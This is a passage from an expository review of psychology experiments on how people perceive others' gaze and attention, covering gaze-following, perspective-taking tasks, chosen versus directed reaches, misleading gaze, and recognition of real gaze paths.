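A face on a blank screen has nothing to look at, but a person in a real room could be looking at any of several things. The observer also often sees the person from a distance or an awkward angle.

Daniel Harari, Tao Gao and colleagues measured how well people judge gaze direction in *Measuring and modeling the perception of natural and unconstrained gaze in humans and machines* (2016). People were more accurate face to face than when viewing recordings, and seeing movement did not explain the advantage. They still judged gaze well when they could see only the region around the eyes. The researchers also trained a computer model to estimate gaze direction, and its performance followed a similar pattern.

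The model even reproduced the Wollaston illusion, in which the same pair of eyes appears to look in a different direction when the face drawn around them is angled differently. Versions trained to recognise objects or faces did not reproduce it. People and the model may therefore combine eye and head direction in similar ways. But the model had learned only to estimate direction, so a person could match its pattern of successes and mistakes without knowing anything about attention.

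*Inferential eye movement control while following dynamic gaze* (Han and Eckstein, 2023) examines how people combine head direction with the contents of a scene. The researchers filmed actors turning to look at another person, from far enough away that the actors' eyes gave little information. Twenty-five observers watched 80 of these 1.2-second videos. They started with their eyes on the actor's head, followed the actor's gaze, and reported whether the actor was looking at a certain person. In half of the videos, the researchers had digitally erased the person the actor was looking at but left the actor's movements unchanged.

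Erasing the person at the target roughly doubled observers' error, so they were not relying on the gazer's head alone. Their first saccade, or rapid jump of the eyes, landed about 2.5° from the target when someone was there and about 5.2° away when nobody was. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) They also took longer to start moving their eyes when nobody was there, about 0.37 seconds compared with 0.31.

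This fits the Bayesian account, in which observers given a vague cue also use their expectations about what people are likely to look at. The head gave a rough direction, and a person standing in that direction was a likely target. But observers could also have followed a simple rule, such as looking at the first person roughly in line with the head, so the experiment does not show that they weighed probabilities.

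In 81 per cent of trials, observers began moving their eyes before the actor's head had stopped turning. The head movements lasted an average of 0.61 seconds, and observers' first saccades began after 0.34 seconds. To find out whether observers were anticipating the target, Han and Eckstein gauged how much information the head had provided by then, using a neural network that estimates where someone is looking from a single video frame. When observers' eyes started to move, the network's estimates were off by an average of 40°, while the observers' saccades were off by 18°.

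Han and Eckstein used the network to measure how much information was in a frame where the head had not finished turning, so this result does not mean that people were better than the network at finding gaze targets. In earlier tests on these scenes, the network had located the final target about as accurately as people when someone was at that location, and more accurately when nobody was.

As a check on the network, ten other people judged where the actor was looking in single frames from the videos with nobody at the target location. They did somewhat better than the network, but the observers' saccades were still more accurate:

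| Average error in direction when observers' eyes started to move | Someone at the target location | Nobody at the target location |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' first saccades | 14° | 22° |
| People judging single frames | 36° | 27° |
| Neural network judging single frames | 42° | 38° |

Observers had a large advantage over the people judging single frames when someone was at the target location, but only a small one when nobody was. Most of their ability to anticipate therefore seems to have come from noticing a likely target in their peripheral vision. The remaining 5° may have come from seeing the head turn, which let them judge where it would stop.

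Observers were told to follow the actor's gaze, but in 22 per cent of trials their eyes left the actor and then jumped back the other way. These reverse saccades tended to occur when the actor's head had sped up just before the observer's eyes left it, suggesting that the turn was far from over. By altering the videos in response to observers' eye movements, Han and Eckstein showed that looking back helped observers' eyes land closer to the target afterwards. So people keep track of the head when judging where someone is looking, and check again if its movement suggests that they looked away too early.

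Observers may sometimes find the target without using gaze. Karmakar and Eckstein (2025), in *The psychophysics of dynamic gaze-following saccades during search*, compared videos with and without a gazer. Without a gazer, first saccades were less accurate only when the target person was at least about 9° from where the observer's eyes started. When the gazer could have been looking at any of several people, the first saccade went to whoever was closest to the gazer. Observers also moved their eyes sooner in these scenes, and more often before the gazer's head had stopped.

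An experiment in which every target was close to the gazer could make people seem better at following gaze than they are. If Ruth looks at the cup next to her hand, Tom may look there too just because it is the nearest thing to her. He would be wrong if she were looking past it at the phone. To show that an observer has used gaze, researchers need scenes in which the nearest or most obvious object is not the target.

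### What the other person can see

Experiments with goggles and barriers test whether people who follow someone's head also consider whether that person can see.

In 2010, Christoph Teufel and his colleagues showed people photographs of gazers in mirrored goggles and told them either that the goggles were transparent or that they were opaque. Cole and colleagues report that the gaze-cueing effect was larger when people believed the gazer could see. In a second experiment, the target was twice as likely to appear on the side the gazer was not facing. Participants managed to direct their attention to that side only when they believed the gazer could not see. The photographs were the same in both conditions, so only the belief could explain the difference.

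Cole and colleagues blocked the gazer's view with a barrier and got a different result. They photographed a woman looking out of a cardboard box with a door on each side. She could see a letter beside the box only when the doors were open. Before each set of trials, they told their 38 participants whether the doors were open, but the gaze-cueing effect was no smaller with the doors closed. In a separate check, five other people always identified correctly which letters she could see. People can evidently work out what someone else can see without this affecting how their own attention moves. Two more experiments by Cole and colleagues led to the same conclusion.

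Stephen Langton had earlier suggested that observers may respond to whether a gazer's eyes are working rather than to what the gazer sees, which could reconcile these results. Someone wearing opaque goggles can't see anything, whereas a woman behind a closed door can still see the door. Differences between observers may also matter. Morgan, Smith and Freeth (2021), in *Gaze cueing, mental States, and the effect of autistic traits*, found that believing the gazer could see significantly affected people with few autistic traits. Studies that average over everyone might miss such an effect.

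Researchers have similarly disagreed about the dot perspective task, in which people are slower to judge how many dots they see when an avatar faces a different number. Dana Samson and her colleagues found a delay of 48 milliseconds in a 2010 experiment with only 16 participants. Some researchers attribute the delay to people tracking what the avatar sees (mentalizing), and others to people's attention shifting in the direction it faces (orienting).

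To test whether the delay depends on what the avatar can see, Furlanetto and colleagues (2015) let participants learn which colour of goggles was transparent and which was opaque, then showed them an avatar wearing goggles of each colour. They found the delay only with the transparent goggles, as a mentalizing account predicts. Conway and colleagues then ran three experiments, one with a cloaking device that hid the dots from the avatar and two with goggles. The delay persisted when the avatar could not see the dots. According to *Beyond avatars and arrows* (Westra and colleagues, 2021), these experiments included an exact replication of Furlanetto and colleagues' design as well as looser versions of it.

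Studies with barriers have also produced conflicting results. Mark Gardner and Lisa Thorn review them in *Submentalizing: Clarifying How Domain General Processes Explain Spontaneous Perspective-Taking* (2024), and report experiments in which they tried to remove orienting from the task. Participants normally see a number, then the room, and have to say whether the number matches the dots. The avatar therefore pulls their attention to one side just as they need to respond. Gardner and Thorn showed the room first, so that participants responded to a number in the centre of an otherwise empty screen.

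In a direct comparison of the two orders, a different number of dots on the avatar's side delayed people by 83 milliseconds with the usual order, but caused no reliable delay with the reversed order. Of two earlier experiments with the reversed order, one had found a delay of 15 milliseconds and the other had not. These results strongly suggest that most of the usual delay comes from orienting. A defender of automatic mentalizing could reply that more than a second passed between the start of the room picture and the number, so any interference from the avatar's view might have faded. Gardner and Thorn expected the interference to last, because it should have made people less sure of their own count.

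Even with the reversed order, people made more mistakes when the avatar faced a different number of dots. Arrows had the same effect, adding about 7 percentage points to the error rate where avatars added about 5, which suggests that the mistakes were not an effect of mentalizing that remained once orienting had been removed. In the last experiment, which also used the reversed order, half of the 80 people answered sometimes for themselves and sometimes for the avatar, and the other half answered only for themselves. The extra mistakes depended on having to switch. Some people had probably answered for the avatar by accident after following instructions to do so on earlier trials, which doesn't require reading the avatar's mind automatically.

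Gardner had earlier reached the opposite conclusion with Bileviciute and Edmonds in *Implicit Mentalising during Level-1 Visual Perspective-Taking Indicated by Dissociation with Attention Orienting* (2018). They turned an avatar's head relative to its body, which they expected to strengthen orienting. This affected an orienting task and the dot task differently, which they took as evidence of mentalizing. The later experiments are more persuasive about the source of the delay because they vary when orienting can interfere and include arrows as a comparison.

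The newest evidence for mentalizing comes from a task in which an object can look different from the gazer's side. Mayrand and colleagues asked people to find a 3, an E or an 8 on one side of an avatar and ignore a different character on the other side. From the avatar's position, a 3 would look like an E and vice versa, while an 8 would look the same. The character the avatar faced could therefore be the target from the participant's side but not from the avatar's, or the reverse. If people consider only where the avatar is facing, what it would see should not affect their responses.

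In the first experiment, which had 220 participants, these mismatches slowed people by about 170 milliseconds with an avatar in the centre and about 150 milliseconds with an arrow. An arrow cannot see the character, so most of the delay must have another cause, perhaps that a 3 and an E are easy to confuse. The extra 20 milliseconds with the avatar might reflect mentalizing. This difference was statistically significant overall, but direct comparisons between the avatar and the arrow in the mismatch conditions were not. Mayrand and colleagues conclude that gaze communicates both where someone is looking and what they see. Their result is compatible with that conclusion but supports it only weakly.

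### Infants and apes

Adults may take account of opaque goggles only because they have learned how people with covered eyes usually behave. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting infants or animals try a new kind of blindfold or barrier. If trying it changes how the infants or animals treat someone else who is using it, they must be applying what they learned from their own experience.

In *Self-experience as a mechanism for learning about others* (2008), Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks tested how 12-month-olds' experience with a blindfold affected their response to a blindfolded adult. Some infants learned that the blindfold blocked their view, while others had a similar cloth with a window in it or merely became familiar with the blindfold. The infants then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards an object. Those whose own view had been blocked were less likely to follow the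 adult's head turn.

Infants might have followed the adult less often only because they had come to treat the blindfold as a sign that there was nothing to see. Meltzoff and Brooks's second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They gave 18-month-olds a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was easy to see through, and these infants became more likely to follow an adult who was wearing it. In both experiments, infants' responses changed in line with their own experience of the blindfold, although the adult's head movements gave them the same directional cue. Simple orienting to the head does not predict this change.

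Fumihiro Kano and colleagues adapted the idea for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019). Each ape first became familiar with one of two barriers that looked alike from a distance. One was opaque, and the other could be seen through from close up. The apes then watched a film in which an object moved from its hiding place while a person was behind a similar-looking barrier. Apes who knew the barrier as opaque tended to look towards where the person had last seen the object, as if expecting the person to search there. Apes who had seen through the barrier did not.

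Heyes explained the similar test with adults by suggesting that something in the film distracted the viewers, so they missed the object moving. This does not explain the apes' results well, because a distraction in the film should have affected both groups. The apes could still have learned a fairly simple rule from the barrier, such as that nobody behind it reacts to what happens in front. But they would have had to extend that rule from themselves to a person, which is close to attributing sight to that person.

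The infants and apes needed to know only whether someone's view was blocked. But a person can have a clear view of an object without attending to it, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. Experiments with goggles and blindfolds cannot show whether an observer understands this.

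## Experiments on reading how attention is controlled

Blocking someone's view can show whether observers care what she can see, but it doesn't answer another of Tom's questions in the café, whether Ruth chose to look at her phone or it lit up and drew her eyes. To study how people might answer that, researchers need actions that end in the same place but start for different reasons, and they need to know the reason each time. They can rarely learn this from everyday footage, since even Ruth may not be sure why she looked.

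Liu and Enns describe a two-stage way round this problem, which they call the action-observation method. Researchers first film actors doing a task, vary something about their attention, such as whether they pick the target themselves, and measure how their movements change. They then show the clips in random order to a separate group of observers, who don't know what varied. If observers respond differently to the two kinds of clip, they must be using a visible difference between the clips.

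The researchers decide why an actor moves but not exactly how, so the clips may differ in unintended ways. These differences cause much of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

### Chosen and directed reaches

Ana Pesquita, Craig Chapman and James Enns used the method in *Humans Are Sensitive to Attention Control When Predicting Others' Actions* (2016). Each of their four actors sat in front of a plexiglass window with two small lights on it. In directed trials, one light came on at random and the actor reached for it as quickly as possible. In choice trials, both lights came on and the actor reached for either one. A camera filmed the reaches through the window.

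In each of four experiments, 30 observers watched clips of these reaches and pressed a key as fast as they could to predict which light the actor would reach for. They could not see whether the lights were on, and the researchers had matched the clips of chosen and directed reaches for overall length. Observers still showed the choice advantage, predicting chosen reaches faster and more accurately than directed ones.

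The final direction of the actor's attention can't explain the difference, because chosen and directed reaches to the left-hand light have the same target. An eye direction detector that registered only where the actor ended up looking would do equally well with both. Guterstam and colleagues, who have looked for a similar distinction in brain activity, cite the experiment as part of the evidence that people automatically build a model of others' attention, which may do more than register gaze direction.

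The result is surprising given how the actors moved. According to Liu and Enns, chosen reaches took longer to get to peak acceleration and followed more curved paths, which one would expect to make them harder to predict. Pesquita and colleagues attribute these differences to indecision, since an actor who has to pick a target may be less certain about it than one who is told where to reach.

Part of the answer is that observers did not need to see the reach. When Pesquita and colleagues cut the clips to different lengths, observers were more accurate about chosen reaches even if the clip ended before the actor began to move. They must have been using some earlier sign, such as a slight change in posture, and already had a good idea of where the hand was going by the time it took its curved path.

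Such signs might come earlier when the actor has a choice, because the actor can settle on a side in advance. An actor waiting for one of two lights to come on can't lean towards the right one until it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an actor's shoulders start to turn 300 milliseconds before a chosen reach and 100 milliseconds before a directed one. If the hand then takes 80 milliseconds longer to get to its peak acceleration in the chosen reach, its movement will look slower, but an observer watching the shoulders will still have 200 milliseconds' more notice.

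Pesquita and colleagues also showed some observers only the actor's head and others only the torso and limbs. Either view was enough to produce the choice advantage. That the advantage remained when the head was out of view counts against a mechanism that reads only the eyes, and fits the earlier evidence that people also use the head and body to judge attention.

### Sensitivity without awareness

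In *New research shows we read the body to reveal the mind*, an interview published by her department, UBC Psychology, Pesquita says that observers did no better than chance when asked directly whether an actor's reach was chosen or directed. She concludes that people are sensitive to the control of attention without being conscious of it.

A less interesting possibility is that observers found some reaches easier to predict without registering why. People read a note written at leisure faster than one scribbled in a hurry because neat letters are easier to recognise, even if they have no idea how rushed the writer was. Chosen reaches may likewise have been easier to read. The observers' speed shows that their responses varied with the control of the actor's attention, but this could have happened even if the observers did not represent control at all.

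The strongest evidence that something social was involved comes from the Autism-spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire on which people rate their own habits and preferences. Observers with higher scores, which mean more autistic traits, tended to show a smaller choice advantage. Pesquita told UBC Psychology that she was surprised by how clear this relationship was. She thinks the sensitivity is probably an early, low-level input to theory of mind.

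The department's summary goes further and says that people with greater empathy are better at reading attention in this way. That interpretation is generous, because the questionnaire also asks about traits such as attention to detail and switching between tasks. Someone with a high score might do worse at a fast prediction task for reasons that have little to do with understanding people.

Liu and Enns accept that nobody has established a causal link between social ability and the choice advantage, but another of their studies suggests a way to look for one. Observers watched clips of people's faces and judged whether each person was looking at pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Observers who believed the person in the clips was evaluating them did worse than those who believed they were evaluating the person, apparently because they were busy monitoring themselves. If the choice advantage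 depends on attending to other people as people, believing that one is being evaluated should also reduce it.

### Attention or preparation

An actor who chooses a target also prepares to move towards it, so observers may have been detecting this preparation rather than the state of the actor's attention. In the same interview, Pesquita said that her group was developing new studies to separate the two possibilities and was recording actors' movements in more detail.

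Pesquita's doctoral thesis from the same year, *The social is predictive*, presents the reaching task as a way to test whether people are sensitive to how attention is controlled, independently of where it is directed. The targets are the same in both conditions, so the task separates control from direction well, but it does not separate control from preparation, which varies with it. The thesis concludes that people model others' attentional states and that their sensitivity arises through "an implicit kinematic process", meaning one that works on how people move. The second conclusion is much closer to what the experiments measured.

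Other experiments show how much people can infer from another person's preparation alone. Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues filmed pairs of people playing a reaching game across a plexiglass screen. The researchers told one player, the initiator, which of two targets to tap. The other player had to reach the same target first in some games and at the same time in others. New observers then watched the videos and predicted where the initiator would reach. Because the initiator was always told where to reach, observers could not have relied on a difference between chosen and directed attention.

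*Predicting Actions Before They Occur* used a similar game to test how much the early signs help. People took longer to respond when the researchers removed the signs from videos of an attacking player, and could be tricked into going for the wrong target when the researchers altered them. Covering parts of the attacker's body slowed people down only if it hid most of the body, so the signs seem to be spread widely across it. This is very similar to the finding that observers showed a choice advantage when they could see only the head or only the torso and limbs. People also got no faster over the session, which suggests that they arrived knowing how a body moves before it reaches for something.

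The choice advantage could therefore arise because people are good at reading signs that someone is preparing to act, and actors who choose may prepare earlier or more visibly. This would explain the results from the cut clips and the separate views of head and body, as well as observers' inability to say which reaches were chosen. It doesn't require observers to represent attention.

The two conditions also differed in the number of lights that came on, with two for a choice and one for a directed reach. An actor making a choice therefore began with two things competing for attention, which might have contributed to the curved paths. Researchers could avoid this difference by turning on both lights every time and using a sound to tell the actor whether to choose, go left or go right.

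A more direct test would require actors to pick a side as soon as the lights came on, without being able to decide beforehand. They would still be choosing but would have little time to prepare. If the choice advantage depends on preparation, it should then shrink or vanish. If it survived, and the movements before the reach were equally clear in both conditions, that would count against the preparation account.

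Even that would show only that observers can detect a difference. To show that observers use the difference as information about attention, researchers would have to ask them to predict something other than the target. In the reaching task, they only had to say left or right. Tom cares why Ruth looked at her phone because the reason affects what she will do next. Similarly, an observer who understood control should make different predictions about how long an actor will stay with a target, or how easily something else will interrupt, depending on how the actor's attention is controlled.

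For now, preparation is a simpler explanation for the choice advantage than a model of attention. But nobody can see another person's attention directly, so any sensitivity to it must depend on posture, movement or context, and preparation may be one of the cues that such a model uses. The choice advantage is therefore compatible with a model of attention, but it is not much evidence for one.

Movement can also reveal states of mind unrelated to the control of attention. Liu and Enns describe an experiment in which Valeria Manera and colleagues filmed the hands of eight people reaching for a block, either to build a tower with a partner or to compete against one. Observers could tell cooperation from competition even when the hand appeared only as a few moving points of light, and the experiment included other conditions to control for speed. These observers could judge the difference explicitly,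 whereas observers in the experiments on chosen and directed reaches could not. Perhaps people have more practice at noticing rivalry than at noticing whether a light directed someone's reach.

### Differences between actors

In 2024, Chouinard, Pesquita, Enns and Chapman repeated the task with 70 observers, some of them autistic, using clips of three actors. They examined how soon observers started to respond and how they moved as they did so, and analysed the responses to each actor separately.

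The choice advantage was larger for some actors than for others, and autistic observers showed a reliable advantage with only one of the three. Liu and Enns add that whether a reach was chosen or directed affected autistic observers' movements fairly late in the response, but non-autistic observers' movements much earlier. So the autistic observers could detect the signal, but they may have needed a clearer version of it, or more time.

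A student pilot study, *Action prediction in autistic and non-autistic observers with perceptual and cognitive load*, made the task harder in two ways. In some trials, three actors appeared and observers had to respond to only one. In others, observers had to press the key on the side opposite the predicted target. Non-autistic observers showed the choice advantage in every condition. Autistic observers showed it only when they saw one actor and had to press the opposite key.

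Oddly, the effect appeared in autistic observers when the response was harder but not in the simplest version of the task. This may just be noise, as expected in a pilot. But choosing the opposite key usually takes longer, which would have given these observers more time to pick up a late signal, in line with the results from Chouinard and colleagues. The pilot's own conclusion is that autistic people may not use body language as effectively as others when predicting actions.

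Neither study shows that autistic observers have particular trouble reading how attention is controlled. They might find early movements harder to read whatever caused them. *Weak Action Predictions in Autism* describes a better way to test that possibility, using a game in which a sound dictates every reach. Poor predictions in such a game could not come from failing to distinguish chosen reaches from directed ones. The experiment was also designed to test whether autistic people understand the actions of other autistic people better, since observers may find it easier to read someone who moves as they do.

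The differences between actors are a bigger problem for the choice advantage than they may seem. The 2016 study had 120 observers in total but only four actors, so although it provides plenty of evidence about how people respond to those four, it provides rather little about responses to actors in general.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why adding observers doesn't help. Suppose the true choice advantage varies from actor to actor with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and there are so many observers that the researchers know each filmed actor's advantage exactly. The uncertainty about the average for all possible actors then depends only on how many they filmed. Its standard error is

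SE = 20 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of actors. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends further than usual on either side when *n* is small, because the researchers also have to estimate from a few people how much actors vary:

| Actors filmed | Standard error | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 ms | average ± 50 ms |
| 4 | 10.0 ms | average ± 32 ms |
| 24 | 4.1 ms | average ± 8 ms |

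If four actors produced an average advantage of 25 milliseconds, the average for people in general could be anywhere from −7 to 57 milliseconds, so there might be no advantage at all. With 24 actors, the same result would leave little doubt that the advantage exists.

Studies with only a few actors can show that some people's movements reveal whether they chose where to reach, and that observers can benefit from this. They cannot establish whether most people's movements reveal it, how large the effect typically is, or whether people regularly use such signals outside the laboratory, where reaching for one of two lights is rare. Liu and Enns list the small number of actors as a limitation of this research.

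### Searching and thinking

Brennan, Watson and colleagues used many more actors in a study of visual search, *Person Perception Informs Understanding of Cognition During Visual Search* (2011). They wanted to know how much of what researchers learn from response times and errors could also be learned by having other people watch the searcher.

In the first experiment, 24 actors looked at photographs of a cluttered office on a computer and pressed a key to show where an object was. Some objects were harder to find than others, and some actors were better at finding them. The researchers also varied whether actors searched actively, by deliberately directing their attention, or passively, by letting the object draw it. Together, difficulty, skill and strategy accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in search performance.

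Sixty-nine observers then watched webcam clips of the actors' heads and upper bodies, without seeing the photographs or the key presses. Some rated how energetic or proficient the actor seemed, others how much the head and eyes moved, and others how interested or pleased the actor looked. Liu and Enns report that all three kinds of rating varied with difficulty, skill and strategy. Ratings of eye movements and positive emotion best predicted performance, accounting for 63 per cent of the variation.

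In the second experiment, another 24 actors opened the door of the real office, searched the room and pointed to the object when they found it. This time the best predictors were ratings of head movements and general activity, which accounted for just over 36 per cent of the variation. The camera gave a poorer view of the actors' faces and there were fewer trials, so the lower figure doesn't mean that attention is harder to read in a real room.

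The difference between active and passive search is close to the distinction between chosen and prompted attention, and the ratings reflected it. But observers rated only visible behaviour or apparent mood, and nobody asked them which strategy an actor was using. The researchers then worked out statistically which ratings went with good performance. The 63 per cent figure is a measure of how much information about a search is visible from outside. An observer could have supplied that information by counting eye movements accurately, without knowing how they related to attention.

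By contrast, Benedek and colleagues asked observers to judge from a person's face whether that person's attention was turned outwards or inwards. Their two anagram tasks make a neat comparison because the person being watched solved the same kind of puzzle in both, once with the letters in view and once from memory.

Liu and Enns suggest that observers may have been detecting differences in eye movements. Earlier work by the same group had found that when people solve a problem in their heads, they make more and shorter fixations, spread over a larger area. With nothing on the screen to inspect, their eyes are less tied to one place. Observers may have done slightly better with videos than with stills because only videos show this movement.

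Those observers could report the difference, though not very accurately, whereas Pesquita's observers could not say whether a reach was chosen. However, the two studies tested different judgements. Both anagram tasks involve deliberate, endogenous attention, and only its direction changes, from the screen to the actor's own thoughts. People have everyday words for this inward attention, like "miles away", and they can often check whether they were right by asking the person a question and seeing whether they answer.

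The same problem arises more naturally in conversation. If Tom asks Ruth a question and she looks away, she may be working out her answer, in which case he should wait, or watching something across the room, in which case he might reasonably look too. Liu and Enns propose filming both kinds of look during real conversations and measuring how they differ. They would then ask observers to tell the two apart in silent clips of equal length. They point out that a few researchers have studied how people perceive such looks and others how people produce them, but nobody has yet done both in one study.

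### Actors who try to mislead

The actors in all these experiments weren't trying to hide anything. But people sometimes control their gaze because others are watching, as when a card player avoids staring at a good hand. In *Reading and Misleading*, Foulsham, Gejdosova and Caunt (2019) tested whether people can disguise their attention and whether observers are fooled.

Twenty participants stood 60 centimetres from a screen a metre and a half wide, so close that they generally had to turn their heads to look across it. In each trial, they chose which of four abstract patterns they liked best while a webcam filmed them. They then watched clips of the previous participant doing the same task and guessed which pattern that person had chosen, without seeing the patterns. Finally, they repeated the choosing task and were told to mislead someone who would be watching, while still choosing the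 pattern they really preferred.

When the person in the clip had no reason to mislead, guessers were right about half the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. When the person was trying to mislead, guessers were right 21 per cent of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance. Participants who were trying to mislead made fewer large head movements and slightly fewer eye movements, although nobody had told them to move less.

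The second experiment had 28 new participants, who chose between photographs of faces and wore dark sunglasses in half of the trials. The sunglasses made no difference to the guesses. When Foulsham and colleagues counted only whether a guess was on the correct side of the screen, guesses were right 73 per cent of the time for honest clips and 41 per cent for misleading ones. With such a large screen, most of the useful information evidently came from the head. Guessers might have relied more on the eyes if the pictures had been closer together.

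The guessers could have succeeded by simply picking the picture that the head faced most, because people tend to look longer at what they are going to choose. In an earlier study by Foulsham and Lock, guessers saw a moving dot that showed exactly where the previous person had looked, and they were right about 70 per cent of the time. More accurate information about gaze led to better guesses, as it would if guessers were following this rule.

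The misleading clips show the weakness of relying on visible movement. Guessers did not know that some of the people they were watching had tried to deceive them, so they had no reason to change their approach. People might do better if warned. A guesser who understood attention might then discount a conspicuous turn of the head, or suspect a person who kept unusually still.

The actors' results are more suggestive. Knowing what an observer will notice helps in misleading them, and participants cut down on the most visible cue without any guidance. They had also just spent a block of trials as guessers, which may have taught them how much a head movement gives away. Infants similarly used their own experience of a blindfold to judge what a blindfolded adult could see. But keeping still is an obvious strategy for anyone with something to hide, and the misleading trials always came last, so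 people may have moved less partly because they had got used to the task.

Faster interactions leave less time for this kind of planning. *Predicting Actions of a Feinting Opponent* used a game in which one player tried to hit a target and the other tried to hit the same target as quickly as possible. Responders were slower in blocks of trials in which the first player was allowed to feint, but their accuracy did not change. The researchers conclude that the feints misdirected them. If the responders knew that feints were possible, though, they may have waited a little longer before moving. That would be sensible, and it would mean that people base how far they trust another person's movements on what they know about that person's aims.

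## Experiments on recognising real gaze sequences

While Ruth chooses her lunch, her eyes move down three dishes on the menu, jump to her phone and return to the second dish. If someone recorded these looks and shuffled their order, each would still be ordinary by itself. Tom, watching the shuffled recording, could tell that something was wrong only if he had some idea of how people's eyes usually move from one thing to the next. That makes a sequence a harder test than gaze cueing, where a single look to the left or right is enough. *Neural encoding of fixation location and order of gaze paths*, which recorded people looking at faces and houses, reports that gaze paths carry information in the order of fixations as well as in their locations.

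### Real and altered paths

In *Predicting the attention of others* (2023), Ziman, Kimmel, Farrell and Graziano showed participants a bright spot moving over a picture. Sometimes the spot followed the recorded eye movements of someone who had looked at the picture, and sometimes it followed a version of the recording that the researchers had altered. Participants had to tell the two apart.

*Predicting other people's attention to understand their mind* (Gueguen and Lockwood, 2023) summarises eight experiments in which 118 participants tried to tell real gaze paths from altered ones. Depending on the experiment, the altered path had its looks in scrambled order, ran backwards, was a mirror image or appeared over the wrong picture. The researchers also compared real and altered paths on blank backgrounds. Participants could tell real from altered in nearly all cases, and could also distinguish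 the gaze of two individuals.

They did this without feedback. Farrell and colleagues, who later adapted the task for neural networks, consider this important. Feedback could have taught people during the session to separate almost any two kinds of movement. Someone who only noticed that the clips came in two kinds would still have to know which kind was human, so scores above chance mean that people arrived with some knowledge of how gaze behaves.

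The display showed only a spot and a picture, so participants could not have read the answer from anyone's eyes, and an eye direction detector would have had no input. Few people outside eye-tracking laboratories have seen gaze drawn as a moving spot, so participants must have connected it with something they knew in another form, perhaps from watching people look around or from moving their own eyes.

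Ziman concludes that people have a rich predictive model of how others' attention will move, and can tell when a path violates it. She also says they succeed by using a combination of visual cues. These claims are compatible, since any model has to work from cues. But if the cues are simple enough, people could succeed with a few rules of thumb and would not need a model of attention.

### Simpler ways to spot a false path

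The most obvious sign that a gaze path has been scrambled is the length of its jumps. Suppose the three dishes on Ruth's menu are at 0°, 1° and 2° across her field of view, her phone is at 10° and her cup is at 11°. If she looks at them in that order, her eyes make jumps of 1°, 1°, 8° and 1°, an average of 2.75°. In a random order the average would be 6.2°, because most of the possible jumps cross the gap between the menu and the phone.

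The other alterations are useful because they leave different things intact:

| Alteration | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled order | The places the spot visits | The order, and usually the length of the jumps |
| Reversed | The places, and the length of every jump | Where the path starts and ends, and which way it runs |
| Mirrored | The order, and the length of every jump | Which way the spot moves, and what it lands on |
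| Wrong picture | The whole path | What the spot lands on |

A reversed path contains the same jumps as the original, so observers can't identify it by jump length or smoothness. They might still notice that it ends where real paths usually begin, such as the middle of the picture. A path shown over the wrong picture keeps its rhythm, but the spot may now rest on a bare wall instead of a face. An observer could notice this just by knowing that people look at things. Blank backgrounds remove this clue because they contain nothing to look at.

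An observer could not succeed in all of these comparisons by using a single surface cue, but a few cues together might be enough. An observer who expected real gaze to move mostly in short jumps, start near the middle and settle on objects would have at least one clue for every alteration in the table, as long as the picture was visible.

To rule this out, researchers would need false paths that obey all three rules. A computer could assemble paths with realistic jumps, starting points and resting places, without taking into account what a person would want to look at next. Someone who sees a figure pointing in a picture will probably look for what the figure is pointing at, whereas an assembled path might go to a nearby lamp. If observers could still pick out the real path, they would be using some knowledge of why people look where they do.

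Observers might also have relied on their own eye movements. People tend to follow a bright spot with their eyes, and this is presumably easier when it goes where their eyes would have gone anyway, so a scrambled path might feel awkward. Observers could feel this without comparing the path with memories of how they look at pictures. They probably weren't making that comparison, since Dawson, Kingstone and Foulsham (2021) note in *Theory of mind affects the interpretation of another person's focus of attention* that people are surprisingly unaware of their own fixations. This explanation fits Graziano's proposal that people understand others' attention with the machinery they use to control their own, but it would not show that observers were thinking about another person.

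Differences between people offer a way to test whether observers judge a gaze path by how easily they can follow it. Dartmouth's *Your Gaze Has a Signature* (2026) describes a study in which about 60 people explored everyday scenes, including an airport and a public swimming pool, in virtual-reality headsets. They differed enough in what they prioritised for a computer model to tell them apart. If ease of following matters, observers should more readily accept paths from people who look at scenes as they do. Similar differences may explain how participants in the moving-spot experiments distinguished two individuals, although they might just have noticed that one person's eyes moved more often.

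Ziman also reports that autistic participants differed subtly from others in telling real paths from altered ones, and takes this as a sign that the task is social. A small difference in a fast visual judgement could have other causes, as could the link between autistic traits and the choice advantage.

Even a perfect score would show knowledge of gaze rather than attention, since observers could rightly accept a daydreaming reader's path as human.

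### Recognising a path and forecasting the next look

Recognising a gaze path as real may be much easier than predicting where it will go, just as most people can tell that a sentence is grammatical even if they couldn't have guessed its last word. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose there are always ten places to look next, five near and five far. A real gaze moves to one of the near places 90 per cent of the time, while a scrambled path is equally likely to move to any of the ten. An observer who knows only this can only predict the next real look by guessing one of the five near places, and will be right 18 per cent of the time.

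The same observer now watches ten jumps, nine of them short. A short jump is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely in a real path as in a scrambled one, and a long jump is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. If the jumps are independent, the evidence that the path is real is

1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40 to 1

If half of all paths are real, the observer can be about 98 per cent sure that this one is, because the weak evidence from each jump adds up along the path. The observer is still poor at predicting individual jumps.

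Success in the moving-spot experiments therefore doesn't show that people can predict where someone's attention will go next, which Tom would need to do to anticipate Ruth's actions. A direct test would stop the spot partway and have participants click where they expect it to go next. Their accuracy needn't be high, but it should beat a simple rule such as choosing the nearest object the spot hasn't yet visited.

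### The same cursor from a person or a computer

People's knowledge of human gaze can also affect how they interpret a single gaze position. Eye-tracking researchers often have to decide whether a cursor marking someone's gaze is on an object or just beside it, knowing that the tracker is not perfectly accurate. Dawson and colleagues asked participants to do this for 20 still images, ten showing a person and ten an object such as a ball. The cursor was at the edge of the face or object, or up to 60 pixels away, and participants said whether it was a "hit".

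In the first experiment, 426 people believed that the cursor showed where someone was looking. They were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to report a hit near a face than at the same distance from an object. They may have expected a person to look at faces, or the faces may just have drawn the participants' own attention.

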